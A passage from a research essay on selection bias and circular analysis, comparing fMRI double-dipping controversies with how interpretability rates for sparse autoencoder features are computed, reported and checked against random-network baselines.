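where R_A and R_B are the reliabilities of the two measures. From earlier studies, Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality scales at no more than about 0.8 and that of fMRI measures at about 0.7. Even a perfect true correlation would then appear as roughly 0.74 on average.

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) covered 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and personality measures. Many were higher than the reliability of the measures should allow. Vul et al. asked the researchers how they had computed the correlations and received answers for 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that correlated strongly, and reported the correlation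 in those voxels from the same data.

Vul and colleagues tested this procedure on noise by simulating 1,000 experiments, each with ten people who had random personality scores and random values for 10,000 voxels. Selecting the voxels that passed a significance threshold and averaging them gave very high correlations with personality. Averaging inflates the correlation further because it cancels the noise specific to each voxel but keeps the chance resemblance to the personality score that led to their selection. The scatterplots also looked convincing, with no outliers.

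Selecting a region using only one group's data can also create an apparent difference between groups. In a study of jealousy that Vul and colleagues discuss, activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked that region because of its correlation in men. A second region, picked for its correlation in women, showed the reverse. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same pattern.

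Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single-step test, and that the reported correlations only describe its results. They also argued that studies of typical size would rarely get large correlations from noise alone. They estimated the bias at about 0.12 by comparing the selected correlations with the independent ones in Vul and colleagues' survey.

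In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search can establish that a correlation exists, but they disputed the other objections. The studies in their survey with correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 participants, compared with 18 across all the studies. Researchers had also treated the figures as more than description. One team had written that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait and a questionnaire only 16%, but selection had inflated only the first figure.

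The estimate of 0.12 is weak evidence because it comes from comparing different studies of different traits. Reanalysing the same data gives better evidence, and Vul and colleagues knew of one case in which Poldrack and Mumford had done this. Using separate data for selection and measurement, they recomputed a correlation of about 0.81 and got about 0.56, which reduced the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%. A single reanalysis can't give a typical figure, but it shows that a real effect can lose half its apparent strength. More recently, *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits* (2025) found evidence against substantial associations between neuroticism and several well-validated patterns of brain activity.

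### False alarms and flexible analysis

The best-known demonstration in this literature concerns a different error, failing to correct for multiple tests. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel for a response to the photographs at p < 0.001. At that threshold, a typical volume of 130,000 voxels will contain about 130 false positives. A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity passed the test, and so did a smaller one in its spinal column. Both disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, even with lenient settings. The study inspired the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper about similar risks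 in the study of neural networks.

Bennett and colleagues distinguished this problem from double dipping. Failing to correct for multiple tests lets noise voxels into the selected set. Double dipping exaggerates the effect in whatever set the researchers select, even if every voxel in it is active, so correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove the exaggeration.

Bennett and colleagues checked five journals for 2008 and found that 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71%) used a proper correction for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 studies did. Many of the others used a customary cutoff, such as p < 0.005 in at least ten neighbouring voxels, regardless of how many voxels they tested. In simulated noise, the ten-voxel rule produced a false positive almost every time, although some researchers had believed it kept false alarms below one in a million.

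Standard corrections could also fail. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) analysed resting scans of 499 healthy people as though they came from experiments, some three million times, so any effect they found was false. At a nominal error rate of 5%, tests of the size of voxel clusters in the most common software packages produced false positives in up to 70% of analyses under some settings. Tests of single voxels did much better. The cluster tests relied on assumptions about how noise spreads through the brain that real scans violated, so checking the tests on artificial noise that met those assumptions would not have revealed the fault.

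Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) examined the analysis choices that researchers make before any test. They gave one dataset to 70 teams and asked each to judge nine hypotheses about which brain regions were active during a decision task. According to *The Failure of Blobology* (Hanson, 2022), 84% of teams found support for one hypothesis, about 6% for each of three others, and between a fifth and just over a third for each of the remaining five. Hanson correctly objects that the disagreement looks smaller if "no" counts as an answer, since on average 80% of teams then agree with the majority. But a reader of a single paper sees only one team's answer, and a lab that ran several reasonable analyses could have found one to support either conclusion on the five contested hypotheses.

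### The reforms

Kriegeskorte and colleagues first recommended avoiding selection, which researchers can do by testing every voxel in the brain and reporting the whole map, with a correction for the number of tests. If researchers need to look closely at a chosen region, they should show that the way they chose it cannot influence the result. If they can't show that, they should choose the region with one set of data and measure it with another.

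Researchers can get the second set in several ways. A localiser is a separate scan used only to find the region, for instance by comparing responses to faces and houses before the main experiment. In a split-half analysis, researchers select the voxels with half the scanning runs and measure the effect in the other half. In leave-one-subject-out selection, they choose the region using data from all participants but one, measure the effect in that participant, and repeat this for each participant. They have to choose the region again each time, because the analysis is still circular if they choose it once from everyone's data and then measure the effect in one participant at a time.

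A localiser removes the bias but does not guarantee a sensible region. Hanson notes that two laboratories using their own procedures to locate the brain's "face area" typically placed it 9 to 10 millimetres apart on one axis.

Five researchers from different sides of the 2009 dispute answered a common list of questions in Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues' *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010). They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but disagreed on whether anyone should publish them. Vul thought they could only mislead, while Nichols would allow them with a clear label. All five agreed that nobody should discourage exploration, as long as researchers present it as exploration.

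They also disagreed about cost. Nichols wrote that "Life is too short and research budgets too limited to require double experiments". He also warned that splitting each person's data in two doesn't produce two independent samples of people, since the same individuals are in both halves. The group agreed that separate runs from the same people are enough for a conclusion about those people, but that a conclusion about the population requires data from different people.

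Two further reforms, preregistration and data sharing, deal with choices that splitting the data cannot control. Preregistration fixes the hypotheses and analysis before the results are known. Shared data let outsiders try other analyses, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues could not do for the 57 papers they flagged. In 2017 the editorial *Fostering reproducible fMRI research* committed two journals, *Nature Neuroscience* and *Nature Communications*, to working with researchers on reproducibility.

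### Whether practice changed

The clearest evidence of whether practice changed would be a repeat of the 2008 count on recent papers, with the same criteria, but the existing evidence is more indirect. Some researchers clearly heeded the warning. *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception* (2021), a study of touch and language, located its regions in one dataset and tested them in another, and named double dipping as the reason. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization* (2022) analysed the whole brain instead of the most active regions, and found that those regions were largely absent from the networks it was looking for.

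Other evidence suggests that the problem persisted. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists circular analysis among errors that were well known but still appearing in journals. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* (2020), a review of 86 imaging studies of language recovery after stroke, found that circular regions of interest were the most common major flaw among its miscellaneous limitations, and cited ten papers for it. The studies reported up to 64 analyses each, and none corrected for the number of analyses. Because the review pools studies from many years, it cannot show whether the practice was declining.

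The most informative check was a laboratory's audit of its own work. In *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022) published all the data they had collected over a decade on one brain response to visual symmetry. They had used EEG, which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and had to choose which electrodes to analyze, as fMRI researchers choose voxels. They had sometimes chosen after seeing the data. For the audit, they recomputed all their results with three fixed sets of electrodes.

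The choice of electrodes made little difference to the basic response, with between 169 and 177 significant results across 249 group averages. It mattered more for differences between experimental conditions, which were usually the headline findings. With the original electrodes, 38 of 40 were significant, compared with 35, 33 and 29 with the fixed sets. Some of that drop may reflect lost sensitivity rather than the removal of bias, because the set that gave 29 covered a wide area where the response was weaker on average. Still, one would expect this pattern if flexible choices matter little for large effects and more for small ones. Makin and colleagues also reported that they had routinely preregistered studies for only about four years, and said they could have started earlier.

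*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) gives a much larger number, but for a different problem than double dipping on noise. Rubinov was concerned with researchers who "discover" a feature of brain networks by comparing it with a null model that leaves out things already known. He evaluated studies from ten journals over five years, judged that 56% contained a circular analysis of this kind, and extrapolated to more than three thousand studies in a decade.

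In Rubinov's worked example, a toy brain network scores 3.02 on a proposed new property. Random networks that match only its number of connections per node score about 2.72, so the property looks significant. Random networks that also match its known clusters score about 3.00, and the significance disappears. The first comparison was flawed because it left out the clusters, and collecting fresh data would not have helped, because the property would show up again. His figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the reforms of 2009 worked, but it points to an error they did not address. Interpretability research has the same weakness when it reports a high score without a null baseline.

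### How far the analogy goes

An SAE with 131,000 features has about as many units as one of Bennett and colleagues' scans has voxels, and researchers in both fields search these units for the few worth showing. Selection bias arises by the same mechanism in both fields, but their circumstances differ in ways that change the remedies.

The most obvious difference from neuroimaging is that new data is easier to get. Nichols's objection to double experiments has little force when researchers can run a language model over more text. Scoring new passages still takes computing time, and features that rarely activate need a great deal of text to supply new examples. But a team that displays a handful of features has no comparable excuse for scoring them on the same passages it used to choose them.

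New text is easy to obtain, but it solves only part of the problem. Testing the same dictionary on new passages is like scanning the same person again, so the results support claims only about that dictionary. A claim that one way of training SAEs gives more interpretable features than another is about a population of dictionaries. It needs new training runs with different seeds, and preferably other language models. For this comparison, a study that scores 100,000 features from one dictionary of each kind has a sample size of one per group.

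Selection is also easier when experiments take little compute. An interpretability team with an automated pipeline can run 200 versions of an experiment and keep the best, which a brain imaging laboratory cannot do. This weakens preregistration too, because the team could have run the whole experiment the evening before it dated its plan. A dated plan means more when the data take months to collect.

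Features also differ from voxels because training produces them by fitting weights to data, whereas the scanner sets the voxel grid before anyone looks at the results. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat weighting as a continuous form of selection. In their extreme example, a flat boundary in a 100-dimensional space can perfectly separate 100 data points into any two groups, even if the points are pure noise. SAE training is less prone to this problem because it rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity and does not use the interpretability score. It could still produce features that look slightly cleaner on the training text than elsewhere, which researchers can check by scoring them on text that the SAE did not train on.

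Learned features cause a second difficulty for split designs. Imaging researchers can map different brains onto a common template and test whether the same location responds again. But a new dictionary trained on the other half of the data may have no counterpart to a given feature in the old one. Retraining can test whether an interpretability rate replicates, but testing a particular feature requires keeping the dictionary fixed or matching features across dictionaries.

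The last major difference is that most imaging studies test whether an effect exists, while an interpretability score measures its size. Lieberman and colleagues could defend inflated correlations by pointing to a valid test behind them, but an interpretability score usually has no such test. Readers compare a detection score of 0.85 with other scores, much as they compared 74% with 16%. Corrected thresholds can't be applied to it until someone specifies what score to expect when there is nothing to find, but the problem of inflated effect sizes carries over directly.

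Interpretability researchers could also easily make another mistake that Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe. Choosing voxels by their average response to conditions A and B biases a comparison of A with B if one condition has less data, even though the selection looks harmless. The chosen voxels are partly those with lucky noise, and more of that luck comes from the noisier condition. Suppose a researcher uses the hypothetical dictionary from the previous section to compare two equally good explainer prompts, testing the explanations from prompt A on about 90 items per feature and those from prompt B on about 23, so that the noise is 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. If the researcher keeps the 10% of features with the highest average score over both prompts, B will appear to beat A by about 0.09 on those features.

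Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a related mistake with recordings from neurons. Researchers find no overall change after a treatment, split the neurons by their initial activity, and then see an apparent effect. The same problem arises when a team rewrites the explanations of its lowest-scoring features and scores them again. Regression to the mean would raise those scores on new passages even without rewriting, so the team needs to rescore the old explanations on the same passages and compare.

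The table sets out how each reform would apply to interpretability scores.

| Reform in neuroimaging | Counterpart for interpretability scores | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the whole brain | Scores for a random sample of the whole dictionary, with the full distribution | Little, except that features without enough examples must stay in the denominator |
| Region chosen by anatomy | A list of feature numbers drawn at random before scoring | Features have no anatomy, so chance has to do its work |
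| Localiser or split-half | One set of passages for choosing features, explanations and prompts, and another for the reported score | Cheaper than in imaging, so the second set can be larger than the first |
| Leave-one-subject-out | Choose settings on all dictionaries but one, and score the one left out | The unit to leave out is a dictionary or a language model |
| Corrected thresholds | Correction across features | Needs a null baseline first |
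| Preregistration | A dated record of the scorer, prompts, threshold and number of runs | Needs evidence that nobody ran the test beforehand, such as data that did not yet exist |
| Shared data | All scores, passages and explanations, including those from discarded runs | Logs of the search matter more, because searching is so cheap |

The imaging figures do not transfer to interpretability. The 42% of papers and the fall from 0.81 to 0.56 come from a field with small groups of participants and noisy instruments, while interpretability teams can use far more data per feature. The small difference that Choi and colleagues measured between validation and test scores is a better guide for a pipeline like theirs. How far it applies to other pipelines depends on how many features, runs and test passages each published rate is based on.

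## What published interpretability rates were based on

Kriegeskorte and colleagues estimated how common circular analysis was in brain imaging by reading the methods of published papers. Reading the reports behind the best-known interpretability figures the same way shows how many dictionaries each team trained, which features it scored, whether the explainer and the scorer saw different passages, and where the threshold came from. These details show where selection could have raised a figure, but not by how much.

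### Six reports compared

The oldest of these reports, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), predates the use of language models as explainers. It labelled the units of image-recognition networks by comparing the image areas where each unit activated with areas that people had marked as showing a concept, such as a lamp or a striped texture. OpenAI's count of over 1,000 well-explained neurons followed in 2023, as did *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and argued that the typical feature was interpretable.

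The most recent report does not use explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, showed a judge five passages, four of which activated a feature, and asked which one did not. When they did the task themselves, they scored above 80% on a third of 105 features.

| Report | Networks or dictionaries | Features or units | Explaining and scoring examples | Threshold | Form of the result |
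|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | 24 networks listed | Every unit in a layer | Same images for choosing a label and scoring it | Overlap above 0.04 | Number of distinct concepts detected |
| OpenAI | One existing network | All 307,200 neurons | Separate, according to van der Ben and colleagues | 0.8; timing not stated in OpenAI's summary | Number of neurons at or above the threshold |
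| Bricken and colleagues | 90 dictionaries shown, one analysed in detail | 4,096 in the main dictionary | Separate, according to van der Ben and colleagues | Main claim concerns "the typical feature" | Examples for every feature in all 90 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Public SAEs and their own; number trained not stated | Over 500; how chosen not stated | Separate | None | Medians with interquartile ranges |
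| Karvonen and colleagues | Over 200 trained and released | 1,000 per dictionary, excluding dead ones | Separate | None | Average accuracy |
| Paulo and Belrose | Four trained for the human test, all used | 105, about 26 per dictionary | No explanations | 80% | Share of features above the threshold |

Readers sometimes have to calculate the uncertainty themselves. Paulo and Belrose's figure of one third, based on 105 features, has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points if the features were a random sample. Beside each median, Paulo and colleagues give the range containing the middle half of the features, such as 0.63 to 0.85 for a median detection score of 0.74. This range shows how much features differ. The median itself is uncertain by only about 0.02 either way with 500 features.

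A score of 0.8 also means different things in these reports. SAEBench tests each feature on 14 passages, ten of them drawn at random. If none of the ten activates the feature, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 71%. The same scorer would get 50% in Paulo and colleagues' detection test, which uses 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. A person guessing in the intruder task would get 20%. Measured from these baselines to a perfect score, 0.8 is 30% of the way in SAEBench, 60% in the detection test, and 75% in the intruder task. OpenAI's 0.8 is a correlation, so it isn't on the same scale.

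*Scaling Monosemanticity*, the 2024 report by Templeton and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, is even harder to compare. According to Paulo and Belrose, a language model was given an explanation, a passage and the feature's activations, and rated how relevant the explanation was. The model didn't have to predict anything, and a vague explanation can look relevant to a passage even if it would be useless for working out which passages activate the feature.

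### Labels and thresholds chosen on the scoring data

*Network Dissection* is the clearest case of double dipping among the six. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that the unit exceeded on only 0.5% of image locations, and treated those locations as its active area. They then measured how well this area matched each of 1,197 concepts:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|} .$$

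Here M is the active area of unit k, L is the area that people marked with concept c, and the sums run over the images. The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Each unit received the label with the highest score and counted as a detector if that score was above 0.04. The same images were used to set the activation level, choose each unit's label and compute the score that was compared with 0.04.

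The resulting inflation was probably small. If a unit's active area were unrelated to a concept, the unit's score for that concept would be about 0.005 at most, because the active area is only 0.5% of the image area. The unit would have to score eight times that by chance to count as a detector. This is most plausible for concepts with few images, and the average scene label had only 38.

Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, which preserved all the information in the layer, and repeated the search. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Each mixture was compared with the same 1,197 labels, so searching among labels can't explain most of the original count.

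Bau and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04 to count detectors. They write that other thresholds gave different numbers of detectors but left the ordering of the networks stable. This is good support for their comparisons between networks, but it gives no reason to prefer one count of detectors to another, so any quoted count should include the threshold.

OpenAI scored every neuron, so it could not have picked a favourable sample, but it could still choose the threshold and the prompts. OpenAI interprets a score of 0.8 as GPT-4's judgement that the explanation covers most of what the neuron does where it activates most strongly. This is a narrower claim than saying the neuron has been explained. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested these explanations by a stricter standard and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and gave little or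 no information about the neurons' causal role in the network. This result doesn't show how much luck raised the original scores, because an explanation that fits only the strongest activations would fail the stricter test even if its original score wasn't lucky.

OpenAI also found that it could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revising the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. This is a sensible way to improve an explanation, and it is double dipping only if the passages used for revision are also used to calculate the final score.

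Paulo and Belrose's 80% threshold looks like a convention. They sort features into five equally wide bins, and the top one starts at 80%. Noise is a bigger concern, because the human judges saw only 10 to 20 questions per feature on average. With 15 independent questions, a feature has a 13% chance of scoring above 80% if the judge's true accuracy on it is 70%, and a 40% chance of scoring 80% or lower if the true accuracy is 85%. The share of features with a true accuracy above 80% could therefore be higher or lower than a third, depending on how many features lie on each side of the threshold.

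### Dictionaries and settings

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096. They call their detailed studies of individual features an existence proof. A single well-tested feature is enough to establish that kind of claim, so picking good examples does not weaken it. Their claim about the typical feature, however, depends on which dictionary and which features they evaluated.

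Researchers' impressions of interpretability can influence a dictionary before anyone scores it, as Bricken and colleagues' account of training shows. They looked for a simple measure of success and found none that satisfied them. They noticed that training on more data made features "subjectively 'sharper'" and more interpretable, and eventually settled on 8 billion data points. A team that tunes its training by looking at features, and later evaluates the same dictionary, has already used some of its evidence to choose that dictionary, though more data may well have improved the features. Bricken and colleagues reduced the problem by publishing examples for every feature in all 90 dictionaries, so readers can draw a random sample from any of them.

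SAEBench gives less opportunity for hidden selection of dictionaries, because Karvonen and colleagues released their whole collection, trained every dictionary on the same data in the same order, and aimed for the same six levels of sparsity with each design and size. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* reports that, for each feature, the benchmark gives the explainer 15 activating passages and gives the scorer four other activating passages and ten random ones. Two of those four come from the feature's 12 strongest activations, so the test favours strong activations, though less than a test built only from top passages would.

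With 1,000 features per dictionary, the average score has a margin of error of about 0.01 if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* averages over 100 features, which makes the margin about three times as wide. The wider margin matters because differences between SAE designs tend to be small. Karvonen and colleagues note that it has been hard to find statistically significant differences with automated interpretability.

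Paulo and colleagues used the same set of features to compare settings and to report results. When they showed the explainer 10, 20, 40 or 60 passages, the median detection scores were 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73. Their main pipeline uses 40, the setting with the highest score. The standard error of each median is about 0.009, so if all four settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest median would be too high by about 0.01 on average. The errors were probably correlated, because every setting was tested on the same features, and that would make the inflation smaller. A correction of 0.01 would be small compared with the gap between 0.74 and the 0.51 scored by explanations assigned at random.

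That calculation is possible because Paulo and colleagues reported the results for all four settings. If they had reported only the 0.74, a reader would have had to guess how many settings they tried.

Paulo and Belrose were more careful when choosing features to tune a small model that judges whether passages are similar. They selected about 300 well-scoring features from a dictionary that they did not use in the evaluation. This kept the tuning features out of the test, although the separation wasn't complete, because one of the dictionaries they did evaluate came from the same layer of the same language model.

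### Features that drop out of the denominator

Anyone who reports an interpretability rate has to decide how to count features that can't be scored. A dead feature never activates in the corpus, so the explainer has nothing to describe. A rare feature activates in too few passages for both explaining and scoring. Teams usually leave out both kinds, so the rate describes only the remaining features.

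How many features drop out depends on the dictionary, the text and the length of the passages. On the web text that Paulo and colleagues used, 30% of the features in their 131,000-feature dictionary had no more than 200 activations, compared with about 10% in a dictionary with 16,000 features. When they switched to the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data, the share for the larger dictionary fell to 15%. Lengthening the passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used in training, cut the share of the larger dictionary's features that never activated from 15% to 5%.

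Suppose a team scores only features with more than 200 activations, and finds that 65% of the scored features pass in the larger dictionary and 60% in the smaller one. The team scored 70% of the features in the larger dictionary, so the share of all its features that would pass is between 45.5%, if none of the unscored features would pass, and 75.5%, if all of them would. The team scored 90% of the features in the smaller dictionary, which gives a range of 54% to 64%. Because the ranges overlap, nobody can say which dictionary has the larger share of interpretable features without further evidence about the rare ones.

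Published findings on dictionary size conflict. Paulo et al. and Karvonen et al. found higher scores for larger dictionaries, while van der Ben et al. cite a study that found lower ones. Different rules for dropping features could partly explain this, though the studies also differ in their models and scoring tasks.

A small corpus makes the problem worse because fewer features activate on it. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and on the larger of their two language models they had to sample 2,000 candidates to get about 250 active features. That was reasonable for a study of how stable scores are, but an estimate of the share of a dictionary that is interpretable would leave out most of the dictionary if it used the same method.

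Truly dead features can reasonably be left out, because they never affect anything and never appear in the network's activations. Leaving out rare features is harder to justify, since a feature that activates once in a million tokens might represent the unusual behaviour that a safety researcher is looking for. If a report gives the number of features sampled, the number dropped for each reason and the number that passed, readers can calculate the rate with or without the dropped features in the total.

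In *Network Dissection*'s human check, raters judged the automatic labels to be descriptive for 71% of the 194 units in the highest layer for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. That is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer's 256. Some of the other 62 units may also have had good automatic labels, so 54% is a lower limit. Bau and colleagues report all the numbers needed for this calculation.

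### Equal weights or firing frequency

Even when every feature has a score, someone has to decide how much each should count. The usual rate gives every feature equal weight. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that this can be misleading, because an uninterpretable feature that is active all the time matters more than one that almost never is. They recommended also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature activates. For a rate with threshold c, this gives

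$$\text{weighted rate} = \frac{\sum_i f_i \,\mathbf{1}[S_i \ge c]}{\sum_i f_i} ,$$

where f is the share of tokens on which feature i is active, and the bracketed term is 1 if the feature passes and 0 if it doesn't.

Their argument relies on an extreme example, a dictionary in which most features each detect one particular pair of adjacent words and a small group of other features does all the reconstruction of the activations. The word-pair features are easy to explain and nearly useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 97,000 word-pair features and 3,000 uninterpretable reconstruction features, and that each reconstruction feature is active on half of all tokens. The ordinary interpretability rate is 97%. But on a typical token, about 1,500 reconstruction features and at most one word-pair feature are active, so the weighted rate is below 0.1%.

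The choice of weights affected the team's own results. Smith and colleagues had changed the training of one SAE design to discourage features that are active very often. With equal weights, there was no clear pattern, and both versions of this design scored slightly below two others. With frequency weights, the patterns were much clearer, and the new version tended to score better than the old one. The weighted average favors the property that the new training was meant to produce, so a team that wanted to promote the method would have had a reason to prefer that average. Smith and colleagues reported both averages and explained why they gave more attention to one.

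They also doubted whether the change was a real improvement, because it might only split one frequent, uninterpretable feature into several rarer ones. A weighted average offers some protection against this. If three features divide the old one's activations without overlapping, and all three are just as hard to interpret, their combined weight equals the old feature's weight. With equal weights, the split would make the dictionary look worse, because three uninterpretable features would replace one.

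Frequency weights have a statistical cost. A few features can dominate the average, so the number of features scored overstates how much evidence there is. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2} .$$

Suppose a team scores 200 features, five of which are active on 10% of tokens and the rest on 0.01%. If the team weights each feature by how often it activates, the effective sample size is about 5.4, and one lucky score among the five frequent features could move the weighted rate by almost 20 percentage points. The team can avoid this by sampling features in proportion to how often they activate and weighting the sampled features equally.

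Equal weights suit someone who wants to know how much of a catalogue of features is usable, while frequency weights suit someone who wants to understand the features active in a particular passage. Smith and colleagues mention that their own earlier studies sampled features uniformly and dropped the rarest ones, so one team's figures from different years can cover different populations of features.

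### How many papers are affected

These six reports can't show how common selection is in the field, because they were chosen for being well known. Well-known reports may be more careful than average, or more heavily selected for striking results. Estimating how common selection is would require reading a complete set of papers, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did.

Van der Ben and colleagues describe an appendix to their 2026 paper as a survey of how researchers evaluate SAEs. The appendix reviews earlier findings about what affects scores, such as the choice of passages and the size of the explainer, but it doesn't count how many papers reused scoring data, dropped features or reported the best of several runs. The share of published interpretability rates affected by selection is therefore unknown.

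A count would be easier if papers disclosed more. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the corpus, the number of activating passages and how the team selected them, the number of random draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Readers could use those details to judge how noisy the scores are. But a team could complete every item and still report the best of 20 runs, because the checklist doesn't cover how many dictionaries or prompts the team tried. It also omits how many features the team dropped, whether the explainer and scorer shared passages, and when the team set the threshold.

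## Experiments with random networks and random features

Someone who knows how many dictionaries, prompts and thresholds a team tried can estimate how much luck raised its interpretability rate. But even a rate that luck didn't raise can mislead if the same procedure would give nearly the same rate for a network that had learned nothing. Researchers can check this by replacing some learned part of the system with random numbers and running the whole pipeline on it, from collecting activations to scoring explanations. The resulting rate is the null baseline.

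The meaning of a random baseline depends on which part researchers replace. When Paulo and colleagues assigned explanations at random, detection scores were close to chance, so the scorer was using the explanations. But they kept the trained network and the trained dictionary, so this baseline can't show whether the explanations described anything the network had learned.

| What the researcher randomises | Where a good score could still come from |
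|---|---|
| Which explanation goes with which feature | Clues in the test passages that make the explanation unnecessary |
| Each token's input vector, afresh at every occurrence | Flaws in the scoring task |
| All the network's weights | Patterns in the text, such as which word is present |
| All weights except the word vectors | Patterns in the text, and what the network learned about single words |
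| The dictionary's output directions (decoder) | Everything the network learned, and learned rules for when each feature activates |
| The dictionary's input directions (encoder) | Everything the network learned, and learned output directions |

### Trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and presented the results at the ICLR conference in 2026. They made three kinds of random network:

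- one with Gaussian noise in place of every weight, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- one with the same noise but with the trained word vectors left in place
- one with the weights that Pythia had before training began.

One control gave the trained network fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

For each version, they trained SAEs on 100 million tokens at several layers and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and tested the explanations. The main score was the AUC on fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. A good average score on either task was therefore little evidence that the network had learned anything in training.

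Trained and random models were easier to tell apart when the models were small. Random versions of the smallest Pythia scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model in 2023. The gap narrowed as the Pythia models grew, which is unfortunate because people most want to interpret large models.

The finding that trained and random networks score similarly also has a margin of error. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 100 features would be uncertain by about 0.04 either way. The trained network could therefore score a few hundredths higher at any one layer without the experiment detecting it. A large difference is unlikely, because the same pattern appeared across many layers and several models.

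The score also seems to depend little on the quality of the dictionary. Heap and colleagues trained much smaller SAEs on Pythia-1B, with 2 features per activation dimension instead of 64 and 4 active features per token instead of 32. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their interpretability scores were about the same.

### What a random network passes on

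A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives real text. The token "papers" always enters as the same vector, and it is still recognisable after passing through the random layers. An SAE can then learn a feature that activates on "papers", and an explainer can easily describe it.

Most of the sample features that Heap and colleagues print for their random networks are of this kind. One activated on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about a tennis club, running shoes or medical simulators. Another activated on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The explanation generated for the "Stark" feature described an abstract theme, people or things with authority over something, although the examples shared only a string of letters.

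A short calculation shows why random weights can preserve such structure. Suppose a sparse list z records which of many possible things are present in the text, and the activations are a mixture of these things plus noise, x = Dz + ε, where each column of D is the direction for one of them. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE that could recover z from x may also be able to recover it from Wx. This calculation leaves out the non-linear steps in real layers. In Heap and colleagues' simulations, small random networks with such a step seemed to preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure. They leave open which of these effects matters more in language models.

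This may also explain why an earlier study of chess, which Heap and colleagues discuss, found that SAEs did considerably better on trained transformers than on random ones. In language, a rare concept often has its own rare word, which a random network can pass on. A knight fork has no such token, so a network has to compute its presence from the moves.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random networks. For each feature, they took the passages with the highest activations and calculated how widely the activation was spread over different tokens:

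$$H_i = -\sum_t p_{it} \log_2 p_{it} ,$$

where p is token t's share of feature i's total activation. This quantity, the entropy, is 0 for a feature that activates only on "papers" and 3 for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens. In the trained networks, average entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

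High entropy alone does not indicate learning, because the noise control had the highest entropy and the worst explanations. Entropy is more informative when combined with explanation scores. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to score worse, while the trained network had some features that activated on many different tokens and still scored well. A rate that counted only such features would probably have a much lower null baseline. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and note that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a feature is.

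### Whether the scoring task explains the result

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs from the billion-parameter Pythia model before and after the model was trained. The SAEs from the trained model scored slightly better on detection. The researchers suggest that the difference between detection and fuzzing may partly explain why their results differ from those of Heap and colleagues.

The choice of task probably explains little. Heap and colleagues also tried detection and found that trained and random networks scored similarly, and the gap Karvonen and colleagues found was small. A feature that activates on one word is easy to score in both tasks, since the scorer only has to look for that word.

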